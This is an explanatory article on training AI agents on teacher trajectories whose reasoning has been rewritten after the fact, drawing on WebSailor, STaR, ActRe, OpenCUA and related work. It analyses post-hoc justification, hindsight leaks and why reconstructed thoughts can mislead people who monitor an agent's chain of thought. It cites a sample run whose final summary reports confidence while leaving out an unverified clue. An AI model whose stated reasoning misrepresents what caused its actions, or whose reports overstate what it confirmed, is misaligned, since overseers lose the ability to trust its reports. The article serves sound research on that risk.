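# Rewriting a teacher's reasoning when training AI agents on its trajectories

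## Why a teacher's reasoning gets replaced, and what counts as the grounds for an action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line. Developers often train one agent (the student) on records of another, usually stronger agent (the teacher) at work. The record of one task is called a trajectory. Many trajectories include the teacher's actions, but the reasoning behind them is missing, is too long, or never existed as text. Developers therefore have a second model write a reason for each action after the fact, and the student trains on those reasons as if they had come before the actions.

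People who want to understand or monitor an agent often read its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. How much they can learn from the chain of thought of a student trained on rewritten reasoning depends on whether the student learned to find good grounds for an action or to make an action look well grounded.

### The agent loop and what the student learns to predict

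Most such agents run in a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. The agent writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and starts again. A search agent might write that it needs a company's founding date, send a query, and get back ten snippets. A thought changes only the context the agent works from at the next step. *ReAct* illustrates this with a cook who finds no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead, a decision that affects the dish only through what the cook does next.

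In symbols, a trajectory is

$$(x, z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_T, a_T)$$

where $x$ is the task, $z_t$ the thought at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. Write $h_t$ for the history, meaning everything that comes before $z_t$. The agent then produces each step in two parts:

$$p_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = p_\theta(z_t \mid h_t)\; p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters.

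Supervised fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ so that the model gives more probability to the tokens (words and word fragments) of example outputs. With an agent there is a choice to make, because the agent wrote only some of the tokens in a trajectory and the environment supplied the rest. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the loss in a form that makes the choice visible. Let $\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$ be the penalty on the $i$-th token $y_i$, given the tokens before it. The penalty is small when the model gave that token a high probability. The loss is then a weighted average of the penalties:

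$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{O}} \ell_j}{n_{\mathcal{A}} + \lambda\, n_{\mathcal{O}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions the agent wrote (thoughts and actions), $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of positions that hold observations, and $n_{\mathcal{A}}$ and $n_{\mathcal{O}}$ are their sizes. Standard practice is to set $\lambda = 0$, so the observations add nothing to the loss, but they stay in the context, where the student can use them.

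The usual argument for this mask is that the search engine produces the search results, so the agent never has to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that without the mask, developers train the model to predict the engine's output as if that output were the model's own choice. But the mask is a convention, and there is some evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 50,000 command-line trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained each size once with observations masked ($\lambda = 0$) and once with observations included ($\lambda = 1$). At the smaller size, the two versions scored almost the same on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 (4.5% and 4.4%). After identical reinforcement learning, the version that had also learned to predict observations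 solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the other. At the larger size, the result was mixed. The version trained on observations scored lower on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but higher when given sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). Yao and colleagues also trained on whole trajectories, including observations, in their early fine-tuning runs.

$\mathcal{A}$ includes both thought tokens and action tokens, and they count equally in the loss. The loss doesn't depend on who wrote a thought, when it was written, or whether it had anything to do with the action that follows it.

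### Why developers replace the thoughts

Developers sometimes have no choice but to replace a teacher's reasoning, because some companies that sell access to a strong model return its answers and tool calls but withhold its raw reasoning. A developer who logs such a model's work gets only a list of actions.

Developers sometimes discard a teacher's reasoning even when it is available. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, built a web research agent from the trajectories of open reasoning models, whose thoughts they could read in full. They kept the actions and observations but had another model write a short new thought for each step, because the original thoughts were wordy and heavily stylized, and a student would copy that style. On a task with dozens of tool calls, the accumulated text also overran the context window.

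Sometimes no one ever wrote the reasoning down, as when a person clicks through a booking site while software logs the clicks. The teacher may also be something other than a language model. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) work with what they call silent experts, such as game solvers, planners and theorem provers. A poker solver may arrive at "mostly fold, occasionally call" by numerical calculation over thousands of game states, without putting any reasoning into words.

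This affects what one can check later. A commercial model that hides its reasoning did produce an original thought, meaning reasoning that the teacher itself wrote before acting, and somebody could in principle compare it with the reconstructed thought that replaced it. The person at the booking site also had reasons, but only in their head. A reconstructed thought for a poker solver's move can be judged as good or bad poker, but its accuracy as a copy can't be checked because the solver produced no reasoning in words.

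### Writing reasons with and without the action in view

The missing text can be generated forward or backward. In forward generation, the writer sees the task and the history before the action is chosen, and samples the thought from $P(z_t \mid h_t)$. In backward generation, the writer also sees the action, and samples the thought from $P(z_t \mid h_t, a_t)$.

Suppose two people watch a silent film of the cook from the kitchen example. The first stops it a second before the cook reaches for the soy sauce and thinks aloud about what to do without salt. This viewer may suggest looking in the other cupboard, asking a neighbor, or leaving the stew bland. The second sees the cook pick up the bottle, then writes that the cook must have been thinking that there was no salt left and that soy sauce was salty enough to use instead. The second account reads better and leads directly to the soy sauce.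 But an apprentice who learns from such accounts will have to decide what to do without first seeing what the cook picks up.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe this mismatch for questions and answers. The writer generates reasoning from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, where $R$ is the reasoning, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, while the student must later generate it from $P(R \mid Q)$. They worry about post-hoc justification (they say "rationalization"), which is reasoning that defends a choice already made rather than leading to it. Such reasoning can look good. In their account, students who train on it learn to reason linearly and confidently without exploring, which fails when they don't know the answer in advance, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

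Part of the gap between the two distributions is harmless, though, and it helps to separate that part out. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z \mid h, a) = P(z \mid h)\,\frac{P(a \mid h, z)}{P(a \mid h)}$$

so thoughts that tend to lead to the action become more common once the action is given. Take some invented numbers. Facing the empty salt jar, an apprentice thinks "use soy sauce" 20% of the time and "look for more salt" 80% of the time. After thinking of soy sauce, the apprentice reaches for it in 90% of cases. After thinking of more salt, the apprentice still ends up with the soy sauce in 5%. Soy sauce then gets chosen in 22% of all cases ($0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05$), and in 82% of those the thought beforehand was "use soy sauce" ($0.18 / 0.22$). A thought that turns up in a fifth of forward attempts makes up four fifths of the training data.

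Rejection sampling gives exactly this distribution. It draws several forward attempts and keeps those that reach the known action. This skews the mix of thoughts, which is the purpose of the training, and the model wrote every thought in the data without knowing the action.

A model that is given the action and asked for a reason offers no such guarantee. Its output depends on the prompt, and it may write things that a forward writer almost never would, because only the action makes them obvious to write. The problem gets worse if the model can also see what happened afterward. Suppose the cook opens the second cupboard ten minutes later and finds it empty, and the reconstructed thought for the soy sauce reads "there is no salt in the other cupboard either." This thought contains a hindsight leak, which is information that was not available when the cook had to choose. An apprentice can't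 know what is in a closed cupboard, so this sentence can teach them to make confident claims about things they haven't seen.

### Where the practice comes from: STaR and ActRe

Two early papers set the pattern for this technique. One of them, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), aimed to have a model improve its own reasoning using questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. The model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, first tried each question with a few worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. The questions it got wrong yielded no training examples, so the researchers put the right answer in the prompt and had the model write its reasoning again, a step they called rationalization. In their sample question, someone asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The option "grocery cart" is marked CORRECT,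 and the reasoning below explains that a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding groceries. The researchers then deleted the hint from the training example and fine-tuned the model as though it had reasoned unaided.

The method worked, within limits. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own successful forward attempts, and 72.5% with rationalization added. Rationalized examples covered only another 8.5% of the training questions. On grade-school mathematics, adding rationalization raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues already wrote the two distributions as $p(r \mid x)$ and $p(r \mid x, y)$, and suggested that the second, which includes the answer, might be a better place to search for reasoning.

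In a sample of early rationalizations, they also found that many followed one scheme (the answer must have some property, this option has it, therefore this option), which looked to them more like template-matching than reasoning. A stranger failure appeared when they left some hints in the training data. One question describes Billy drinking coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the options include an airport and a train station. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station. It had learned that the hinted answer is always right, so it gave that answer even though its reasoning didn't support it.

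Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, extended the idea from answers to agents' actions. Their agent worked in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On tasks the agent had failed, they made it explore by replacing its action at each step, with probability one half, with a randomly drawn one. A second prompt, ActRe, had a GPT-3.5 model write a reason for the drawn action. They put that reason before the action, so the finished trajectory reads as if the agent had reasoned first and then acted. They kept only the composed trajectories that ended in success.

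After two rounds of this, the agent's success rate on unseen AlfWorld tasks rose from 86% to 96%. On WebShop it rose from 45.4% to 49.0% after one round, close to the human average of 50%. It is hard to tell how much the written reasons contributed, because the paper's ablations vary the reward scheme and the base model but not the reasons. On WebShop, supervised fine-tuning on the first round's successful trajectories alone reached 45.6%, so nearly all of the gain there came from also training the model away from its failed attempts.

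### Three things that "grounds" can mean

ActRe is a useful example because we know how its explored actions were chosen. Suppose the task is to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet, and the randomly drawn action is "go to cabinet 1." A reason in the style of the ActRe prompt would be that spray bottles are usually in cabinets, on countertops or near the sink, and that the agent can check these one by one, starting with cabinet 1. This reason is sensible and relies on nothing the agent couldn't see from the middle of the room, but it played no part in the choice, which a random number generator made.

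Whether the thought gives the grounds for the action depends on which of three things "grounds" means. The *teacher's cause* is whatever produced the teacher's action, such as a random draw, a solver's arithmetic, a hidden chain of thought or a habit. *Support* is the set of reasons in favor of the action, given what was known at that step. The *student's cause* is whatever produces the action when the student later works on its own. This division is the reference's own; papers in the field mostly use the words "reasoning" or "rationales", and the meaning has to be inferred from context.

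The spray-bottle thought has support, but it is completely wrong about what caused the teacher's action. That may be fine for a developer who only wants a competent student. Someone who monitors the student's chain of thought needs to know what causes the student's actions, and knowing whether the thoughts in the training data have support or give the teacher's cause isn't enough to tell them. Two students can reach the same low loss but choose cabinet 1 for different reasons. One may write the sentence about cabinets and go to cabinet 1 because of it. The other may choose cabinet 1 from the description of the room, and write the sentence because similar sentences come before such actions in its training data.

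Backward generation is probably prone to an awkward case in between. A writer who knows the action tends to state it more or less plainly in the thought, and a student can then copy its action from its own thought. The action then does depend on the text, but the student chose it somewhere in the opening words, before giving any reason.

Faithfulness usually means the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the model's action or answer. People who read the text can judge whether it supports the answer much more easily than whether it describes the cause. Zelikman and colleagues asked twenty crowdworkers to rank explanations by how well they justified the correct answer. The crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to those that humans had written. However, the human explanations were a weak comparison, since they came from a dataset in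 which "Rivers flow trough valleys" occurs over 400 times, once in the test as the reason why fungus grows in caves. The ranking also could not show how the model had arrived at its answers.

The teacher's original reasoning can also be flawed. A model's reasoning can be unfaithful even when its prompt doesn't contain the answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the model might pick an answer immediately and then write a rationale to fit, and that this is hard, perhaps impossible, to rule out. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning before it was sound, either. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of correct answers by hand and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6% of those from their thought-and-action agent and 14% of those from a model that reasoned without tools.

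Original thoughts do seem to affect what a model does. GPT-J answered more questions correctly when it reasoned first, and Yao and colleagues could steer their agent mid-task by editing what it had written. But an average benefit, or one successful edit, is weak evidence that any particular thought was the reason for the action after it. When a developer replaces an original thought with a reconstructed one, the original may have been a faithful account or already a justification, and the developer can't tell which by comparing the two texts. Finding out takes experiments on the model itself, such as changing a thought and checking whether the action changes too.

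## WebSailor: a research agent trained on rewritten thoughts

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published WebSailor, a family of web research agents with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in July 2025. Its developers had the teacher's full original thoughts but replaced them with rewritten ones, so they had both versions for the same actions, which is unusual.

Li and colleagues made the training questions hard on purpose. They started from a rare entity in the database Wikidata, added related entities from the web until they had a dense graph, and wrote a question about part of it. Then they made the facts vague, so that an exact date might become "in the early 2010s." In one question, the agent has to name a scientific chronology that reconstructs past environmental conditions and ends in the year the author of an early Christian hymn died, around the middle of the 5th century. The answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring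 Chronology: 300-450 A.D." Human researchers could not solve such questions within two hours, and OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them.

Open reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they act, could solve part of the set. DeepSeek-R1 with browsing tools got 38.9% right on single attempts. WebSailor's training data uses the actions from successful runs by reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, but not the thoughts.

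### Length and style as reasons to rewrite

Li and colleagues call the problem of overlong thoughts "context overload." Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls and the model writes 1,000 tokens of thought before each. The thoughts fill 20,000 of the 32,000 tokens that WebSailor's training data allowed per trajectory, leaving 12,000 for all the search results and page summaries. If each thought were 100 tokens long, 30,000 would remain.

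WebSailor also warns of stylistic contamination, meaning that a student model that copies a reasoning model's verbal habits may not develop its own ways of exploring and may do worse on unfamiliar problems. The paper doesn't test this conjecture. The model that writes the replacement thoughts has verbal habits too, so the student may copy that model's shorter style instead.

Two months earlier, in *WebDancer*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) from the same lab trained research agents on either short or long thoughts, all of them original. The short ones came from GPT-4o running in the usual agent loop, and the long ones from the reasoning model QwQ-Plus, whose thinking they recorded at each step. They tested three students on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. They counted a run as invalid if, for instance, the student repeated itself until it ran out of context.

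| Student | Thoughts in training | Solved within three tries | Invalid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller non-reasoning model | short | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| Smaller non-reasoning model | long | 35.9% | 21.4% |
| Larger non-reasoning model | short | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Larger non-reasoning model | long | 45.6% | 13.6% |
| Reasoning model | short | 44.7% | 1.0% |
| Reasoning model | long | 58.3% | 13.3% |

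Long thoughts did cause breakdowns, as expected from the argument about length. But all three students still solved more questions with long thoughts, and the reasoning model solved far more. WebSailor's students were ordinary Qwen-2.5 models, which gained least from long thoughts, so short ones were a reasonable choice for them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because GPT-4o and QwQ-Plus also chose different actions.

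*WebDancer* trains its student to act with more text in its context than the teacher had. The teacher, QwQ-Plus, had not trained on inputs that contained its reasoning from earlier steps, so Wu and colleagues removed that reasoning from its input at each new step. They kept it in the student's training data.

### How the new thoughts get written

With the original thoughts stripped out, Li and colleagues went through each WebSailor trajectory in order and had a separate instruction-following model, $\pi^*$, write a new thought for each step. In the notation used above, with hats on everything rewritten:

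$$\hat z_t \sim \pi^*(z \mid \hat h_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad \hat h_t = (\hat z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, \hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The writer receives the history $\hat h_t$, the action $a_t$ that the thought must lead to, and the observation $o_t$ that the action produced. The student later has to write the same thought from $\hat h_t$ alone.

The history contains the rewritten thoughts for earlier steps and none of the originals. This lets the new thoughts read as one continuous account, and the history matches what the student will have in its context. But the teacher's plans are lost. If QwQ's thought at step 2 was a plan to check three candidates in turn, the writer at step 5 is given the action of opening a page about the third candidate but not the plan behind it, so it has to invent a reason. That reason becomes part of the history for step 6.

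Li and colleagues asked for a "concise, logical justification" of each action. In the previous section's terms, they were asking for support, and nothing in the procedure ties the justification to what caused the teacher to act. They describe the stripped trace as containing the "what" and the "how" of the solution but not the "why," although the text they removed contained the teacher's own account of why. They could have compared that account with the new justification at each step, but they report no such comparison.

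Showing the writer the action makes this backward generation, with the benefits and risks already described. Showing it the observation is harder to defend. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(z \mid h, a, o) = P(z \mid h, a)\,\frac{P(o \mid h, a, z)}{P(o \mid h, a)}$$

A search engine receives only the query, not the thought behind it. Given the history and the query, the results don't depend on the thought, so the fraction equals 1 and $o$ drops out. A writer trying only to infer the teacher's thought could therefore ignore the results. If the results change what it writes, they are most likely adding hindsight.

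One exception is when the teacher half remembered a fact from its training and searched only to confirm it. The writer can then infer from the results something about what the teacher may have known, but a student without that memory can't honestly reproduce the thought. Li and colleagues don't explain why they included $o_t$.

### A hindsight leak, worked through

The following example uses the tree-ring question to show how a leak could arise. The question and its answer come from the paper, but the rest is constructed.

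Suppose the agent has found a hymn writer who died in about 450. Its next action is a search for "chronology of past environmental conditions ending 450 AD." Ten results come back, and one has the title "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D." A clean thought for this search might read:

> The writer died in about 450, so the chronology should end around then. It could come from tree rings, ice cores or lake sediment. I'll search by the end year and leave the type open.

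A leaking thought for the same search might read:

> The writer died in about 450, so this must be the tree-ring series that runs from 300 to 450. I'll search by the end year to confirm its title.

The question mentions neither tree rings nor the year 300. The writer of the second thought took both from the results of a search that the agent had not yet run. The second thought still reads as the better one, because it is more specific and turns out to be right.

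Fine-tuning then trains the student to predict the token "300" from a history in which nothing points to it. The student can't learn where the number came from, but it can learn that thoughts at this point in a task tend to contain precise facts. On a new question, it may then make up a fact and even search for a series that doesn't exist.

Some leaks are much harder to spot. Consider a third constructed thought:

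> Tree rings give exact years, so a tree-ring series is the likeliest match for an exact year of death.

An agent could well have had this thought before seeing the results, and a careful reader would accept it. But if the writer chose tree rings over ice cores because it had already seen the results, the guesses in the training data will be right far more often than guesses made without that knowledge. The difference only shows across many examples.

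The tone of a rewritten thought can also leak the outcome of a search. A successful trajectory still contains searches that found nothing, and the writer knows which ones they were, so it may sound hopeful before searches that succeed and tentative before those that fail. The student can't know in advance how a search will turn out, so when it imitates this pattern, its expressed confidence is a poor guide to whether the search will succeed.

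The damage is limited because the writer sees only one step ahead. By step $t+1$, the observation $o_t$ is part of the history, so the agent may use it. WebSailor's writer sees the final answer only when it appears in the trajectory, whereas the hint in *STaR*, described in the previous section, revealed it from the start. The thought most at risk is the one just before the answer appears, where a leak makes the agent seem to know the answer before looking it up. Li and colleagues don't report how often leaks occur in their data.

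### Filters, training and results

Li and colleagues kept a trajectory only if it ended in the correct answer, was no longer than 32,000 tokens, and contained more than five tool calls. These filters don't catch leaking thoughts, because none of them checks the content of the thoughts. A little over 2,000 examples remained, and the students trained on the thoughts and actions in them, with the observations masked.

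Li and colleagues then trained the student with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training favors the attempts that earn more reward. The student made eight attempts at each question. The correct answer counted for 90% of the reward and the correct format for 10%. The reward depended on the tags around each thought but not on the reasoning inside them. Questions on which all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed provide no training signal under this method, so the researchers replaced them with copies of other questions from the same batch, which made training two to three times as fast as an earlier approach. They stopped after 50 steps because the process was still slow.

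WebSailor's main test was BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are very hard to find online. The largest WebSailor answered 12.0% of the English questions and 30.1% of those in a Chinese counterpart. The best earlier open agent in the comparison, a version of WebDancer, scored 3.8% and 18.0%. OpenAI's Deep Research was well ahead at 51.5% and 42.9%. Size alone doesn't explain WebSailor's lead over other open agents, since its 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% in English, compared with 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter WebDancer.

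We can't tell from the results how much of this came from the rewritten thoughts. The only experiment that removes part of the training compares reinforcement learning with and without the fine-tuning stage before it. The model that skipped fine-tuning ended up clearly worse, especially on BrowseComp, and used fewer tool calls. So the 2,000 fine-tuning examples mattered, but they combined hard questions, a strong teacher's actions and new thoughts. Comparing WebSailor with WebDancer doesn't isolate the rewriting either, because WebDancer's training data was much easier, with more than half of its trajectories needing only two tool calls. Isolating it would require training the same student on the same trajectories with the original thoughts, with the rewritten ones, and with none, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

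The WebSailor paper includes a sample run, which gives some idea of how the trained agent writes. The task is to identify a software developer from several clues (a solar-powered fridge, a rustic life, memories of a conference in Edinburgh, a liking for caving) and then find the first computer he bought with his father. At step 8 the agent notes that it has not confirmed the caving clue and searches for it, but it does not follow up after that. Its last thought begins, "To arrive at the answer 'Atari 130XE', I first needed to identify", and recounts the search as already finished. There the agent lists caving among the clues, omits it from what the searches confirmed, and says it is confident.

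The answer is correct, but someone who read only that last thought would not learn that one clue was still unresolved. The thought reads like an explanation for an audience, as one might expect from a model trained on justifications. One run can't show where the habit came from, though, and models often sum up this way without such training.

### What other research agents did with the thoughts

Two months later the same lab published a successor, *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It had open models solve the training questions and kept the successful trajectories by rejection sampling. The paper describes no rewriting step. The lab also started from a student that was already a reasoning model and raised the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, which makes both arguments for rewriting much weaker.

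The new agent had 30 billion parameters and scored 24.4% on the English BrowseComp after fine-tuning and 35.3% after reinforcement learning. Even with its context cut back to 32,000 tokens, it scored about 16%, more than the original 72-billion-parameter WebSailor. This shows that a strong research agent can be trained without rewriting the teacher's reasoning, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the student, the questions and the tools had all changed too.

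A sample run from WebSailor-V2 is much less tidy than the one above. In one thought the agent writes little more than "No obvious hits." In another it guesses at companies for most of a page, ruling out Netflix because of its founding date. It follows a wrong lead about an insurance firm for two steps and then drops it. The run is tedious to read, but a monitor can see where the agent was unsure. This style may come from the base model as much as from the training data.

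Alibaba kept one form of rewriting. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes its use in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. For each step of an existing trajectory, the developers explored which other actions would have been feasible. They then rewrote the trajectory as a series of explicit decisions, keeping the original choices. The resulting text presents several options, but the choice among them was already fixed, so the risk of post-hoc justification remains.

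The report also describes another remedy for overlong histories. In one mode, the agent keeps a running summary. At each step it sees only the question, that summary, and its latest action and result, so old thoughts don't accumulate, however long they were.

Other developers mostly left the teacher's thoughts unchanged and fixed other faults in the trajectories. *MiroThinker* (2025), from the company MiroMind, reports that even the raw trajectories of leading models contained repeated text and invalid tool calls, with wrong tool names or malformed arguments. The team filtered and repaired these trajectories. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports the same faults in newer data, along with agents that didn't retry after an error.

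*MiroThinker* also handles differently the two problems that led Li and colleagues to rewrite the teacher's thoughts. The team collected trajectories from several teachers to avoid copying one model's style. To save context, the agent keeps every thought and action but drops all but the five most recent tool results. This allows up to 600 tool calls in a 256,000-token window, and the team saw no loss in performance. However, reinforcement learning made the agent's reasoning excessively long and repetitive.

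*WebCoT* (2025) goes further than WebSailor by changing the agent's steps as well as its thoughts. It cuts failed steps out of a trajectory and replaces the original thoughts with new ones that plan ahead. This could leak more than one observation. If an agent tried a wrong link, learned from it and then found the right one, the edited version goes straight to the right link, and the new thoughts can present what the agent learned by failing as foresight.

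Another part of *WebCoT* is easier to justify. The system samples several actions, scores them, and writes out that process as the thought. Because the scoring happened before the choice, the text can describe the actual cause of the action, even though no model originally reasoned in those words.

### Deleting thoughts instead of rewriting them

*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that shortens trajectories without adding any words. The method is based on the observation that one thought can serve several actions. In one example, an agent has to find out which of two films had the director who was born first. It starts by working out that it needs both directors and their birth dates. After looking up the first director, it can look up the second without thinking again.

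To find thoughts that a trajectory can do without, they measure how predictable its actions are. For an action $a_j$ with $M_j$ tokens and a context $h$, they compute the average log-probability

$$\ell(a_j \mid h) = \frac{1}{M_j} \sum_{m=1}^{M_j} \log p(a_{j,m} \mid h, a_{j,<m})$$

They always keep the first thought. From step 2 on, they try removing each thought in turn and compute how far $\ell$ falls for the action at that step and for every later action. If $\ell$ doesn't fall by more than 0.001 for any of these actions, they delete the thought. A fall of 0.001 could lower a token's probability from 90% to about 89.9%, for example. Each deletion changes the context for the next test, so small losses can add up over a long trajectory.

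Cheng and colleagues checked this shortcut against a more direct test. They removed all the thoughts after a certain step, had the model generate each later action four times, and counted how often it matched the original. The model usually recovered the action when the log-probability had barely fallen.

They took successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to decide what to delete, and fine-tuned that same model on what remained. Then, during reinforcement learning, they applied the test to the student's own successful runs and trained it to end its thinking immediately where a thought was dispensable. On a set of search questions, the student used 62% fewer reasoning tokens than a model with ordinary training, with a success rate of 35.0% compared with the other model's 35.75%. It used 32% fewer on a science game and 80% fewer in a simulated shop,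 also with success rates close to those of ordinary training.

Deleting thoughts cannot add new claims to the text, whereas rewriting them can. The teacher wrote every remaining thought before it acted, so the wording cannot reflect later observations. Later actions do help decide which thoughts stay, which changes the mix of thoughts in the data, much as rejection sampling does.

The test still doesn't identify the teacher's reasons. It checks whether Qwen can predict an action without the thought, but DeepSeek may have needed a thought that Qwen doesn't. A thought can also pass the test without containing any reasoning. If it merely states the next search query, deleting it makes that query much harder to predict, so the method keeps it.

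Deleting thoughts leaves gaps for someone who monitors the student, whereas rewriting them might leave false accounts. After the full training, the student acted without writing a thought at 70% of its steps in the science game but at only 6% in the search tasks. Most of the reduction in tokens on search came from shorter thoughts, which fell from an average of 259 tokens to 117 during reinforcement learning. The student could therefore skip few thoughts altogether on research tasks like WebSailor's.

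## Computer-use agents: explaining a recorded click or working it out again

A computer-use agent gets a screenshot, then clicks, scrolls or types. Developers often train such agents on recordings of people doing everyday tasks. The recordings contain every click but no thoughts. Developers can add the thoughts by backward generation, with the recorded click in view, or by forward generation, from the screen and history alone.

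Three systems published in 2025 tried one or both approaches. Their scores are now outdated, but they remain useful for comparing training methods within one paper. The usual test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, where a script checks the result. The best of the three systems completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured 86.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 84.2% for the open model Kimi K3, 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for its own agent, which has only 27 billion parameters. Long tasks are still difficult. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 64.2 and the 27-billion-parameter agent 36.9.

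### PC Agent-E: a thought for each recorded action

For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded only 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then went through each recording in order to recreate the thought behind each action. At each step it received the task, the earlier actions with the thoughts it had already written for them, the screenshot from before the action, and the action itself. Unlike the writer in WebSailor, it did not see what happened next, so it could not leak the result of a click into the thought.

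The model that wrote the thoughts was shown where each click went, because He and colleagues marked the spot in red on the screenshot and usually supplied the element's name too. They told the model in the prompt not to mention the marks, since these were "added after the fact", and to write as if thinking in real time. This keeps the words "red box" out of the training data, but the model still has the answer when it writes. If a toolbar has twelve similar icons, the model's thought will pick out the right one without hesitation, and the student has to learn to write the same sentence without the mark.

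Training the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on these human actions and reconstructed thoughts raised its success rate on a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks from 14.9% to 17.2%, or about three more tasks.

A second step helped far more. At each recorded screen, He and colleagues had Claude write a thought and then propose a next action, nine times, without showing it what the person had done. They kept all nine proposals, whether or not they matched the recording. With these added to the training data, the student scored 36.0%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 32.6%.

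The comparison can't show that forward generation beats backward generation, because the second training set was ten times as large and Claude had chosen most of its actions. A fair test would have a model explain those same Claude actions afterward, which He and colleagues didn't do.

They did run another control, in which Claude attempted each of the 312 tasks ten times from start to finish and the student was trained on those runs, thoughts included. That student also got a similar quantity of forward thoughts but scored only 26.2%. Much of the gain probably came from the screens, because a person had steered the computer into a sensible state before each of Claude's proposals, whereas in its own runs Claude's early mistakes spoiled the later steps.

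### Screenshots that give the click away

A screenshot taken as a person presses the mouse button can reveal where to click, even before anyone adds written reasoning to the recording. The pointer is already over the target, and the target may have changed color. A student trained on such screenshots can learn to click wherever the pointer is. This works on the training data but fails when the student works alone, because the pointer is then wherever the student's last action left it.

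*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking the screenshot from earlier in the video. For each click, the software finds the moment the mouse started moving toward the target, then searches backward for the last visually distinct frame. The student trains on that frame.

This fixes the student's input, but the model that writes the thoughts still gets extra help. It sees a red marker on the click, as PC Agent-E's writer does, and an enlarged image of the surrounding area. The enlargement could also leak information. Two of the student models accept at most 829,440 pixels per image, 40% of an ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen, so the writer may quote a small label that the student can't make out. Training on such thoughts could teach the student to state a label's text without reading it.

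### How OpenCUA uses people's mistakes

OpenCUA's public dataset is much larger than PC Agent-E's, with 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu that average 18.6 steps each. Recordings on this scale contain many misclicks. PC Agent-E used simple rules to filter faulty steps out of its data. Wang and colleagues wanted to make some use of such steps in OpenCUA, because a student trained only on flawless runs never learns how to recover from an error.

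They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet three roles:

- The generator writes the thought for each step. It sees the goal, the screenshots, the action and the history, including comments on earlier steps.
- The reflector compares the screens before and after the action, and checks both the action and the thought. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and the student does not train on that step. If the step was right, it describes what changed.
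- The summarizer rewrites vague goals more precisely and rates each recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits the goal.

Suppose a person trying to insert a table clicks the chart icon beside the table icon, and a chart window opens. The reflector flags the click, so the student never learns to imitate it. The generator receives the reflector's comment when it writes the next thought, which might begin, "A chart window opened, which isn't what I need. I'll close it and choose the table icon." Although the reflector had looked ahead, this thought contains no hindsight leak because the chart window is already on the screen.

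The reflector also checks the generator's thought for the current step while it can see the later screen. If its objections lead to a revision of that thought, they could introduce information about what the click did.

The summarizer raises a different problem because it changes the task after the person has done it. If the task was to make "a chart" and the person made a bar chart, the new goal may say "a bar chart". This is sensible, since the generator would otherwise have to invent a reason for choosing bars. PC Agent-E's annotators could also edit a task description to match what they had done. But both students then train on requests that fit the actions unusually well, while real users are often vague. A student could learn to write confident thoughts when it should ask which kind of chart the user wants.

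### What the thoughts added to OpenCUA's score

A model trained on about 27,000 recordings with screenshots and actions but no thoughts succeeded on 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The gap does not measure the value of reasoning, because OpenCUA-72B also had more recordings, a much richer mix of other training data, and 8,000 runs by OpenAI's o3 working with a model that locates items on the screen. The test setup also affects OpenCUA-72B's success rate, which Yu and colleagues later measured at 59.3% under their own protocol.

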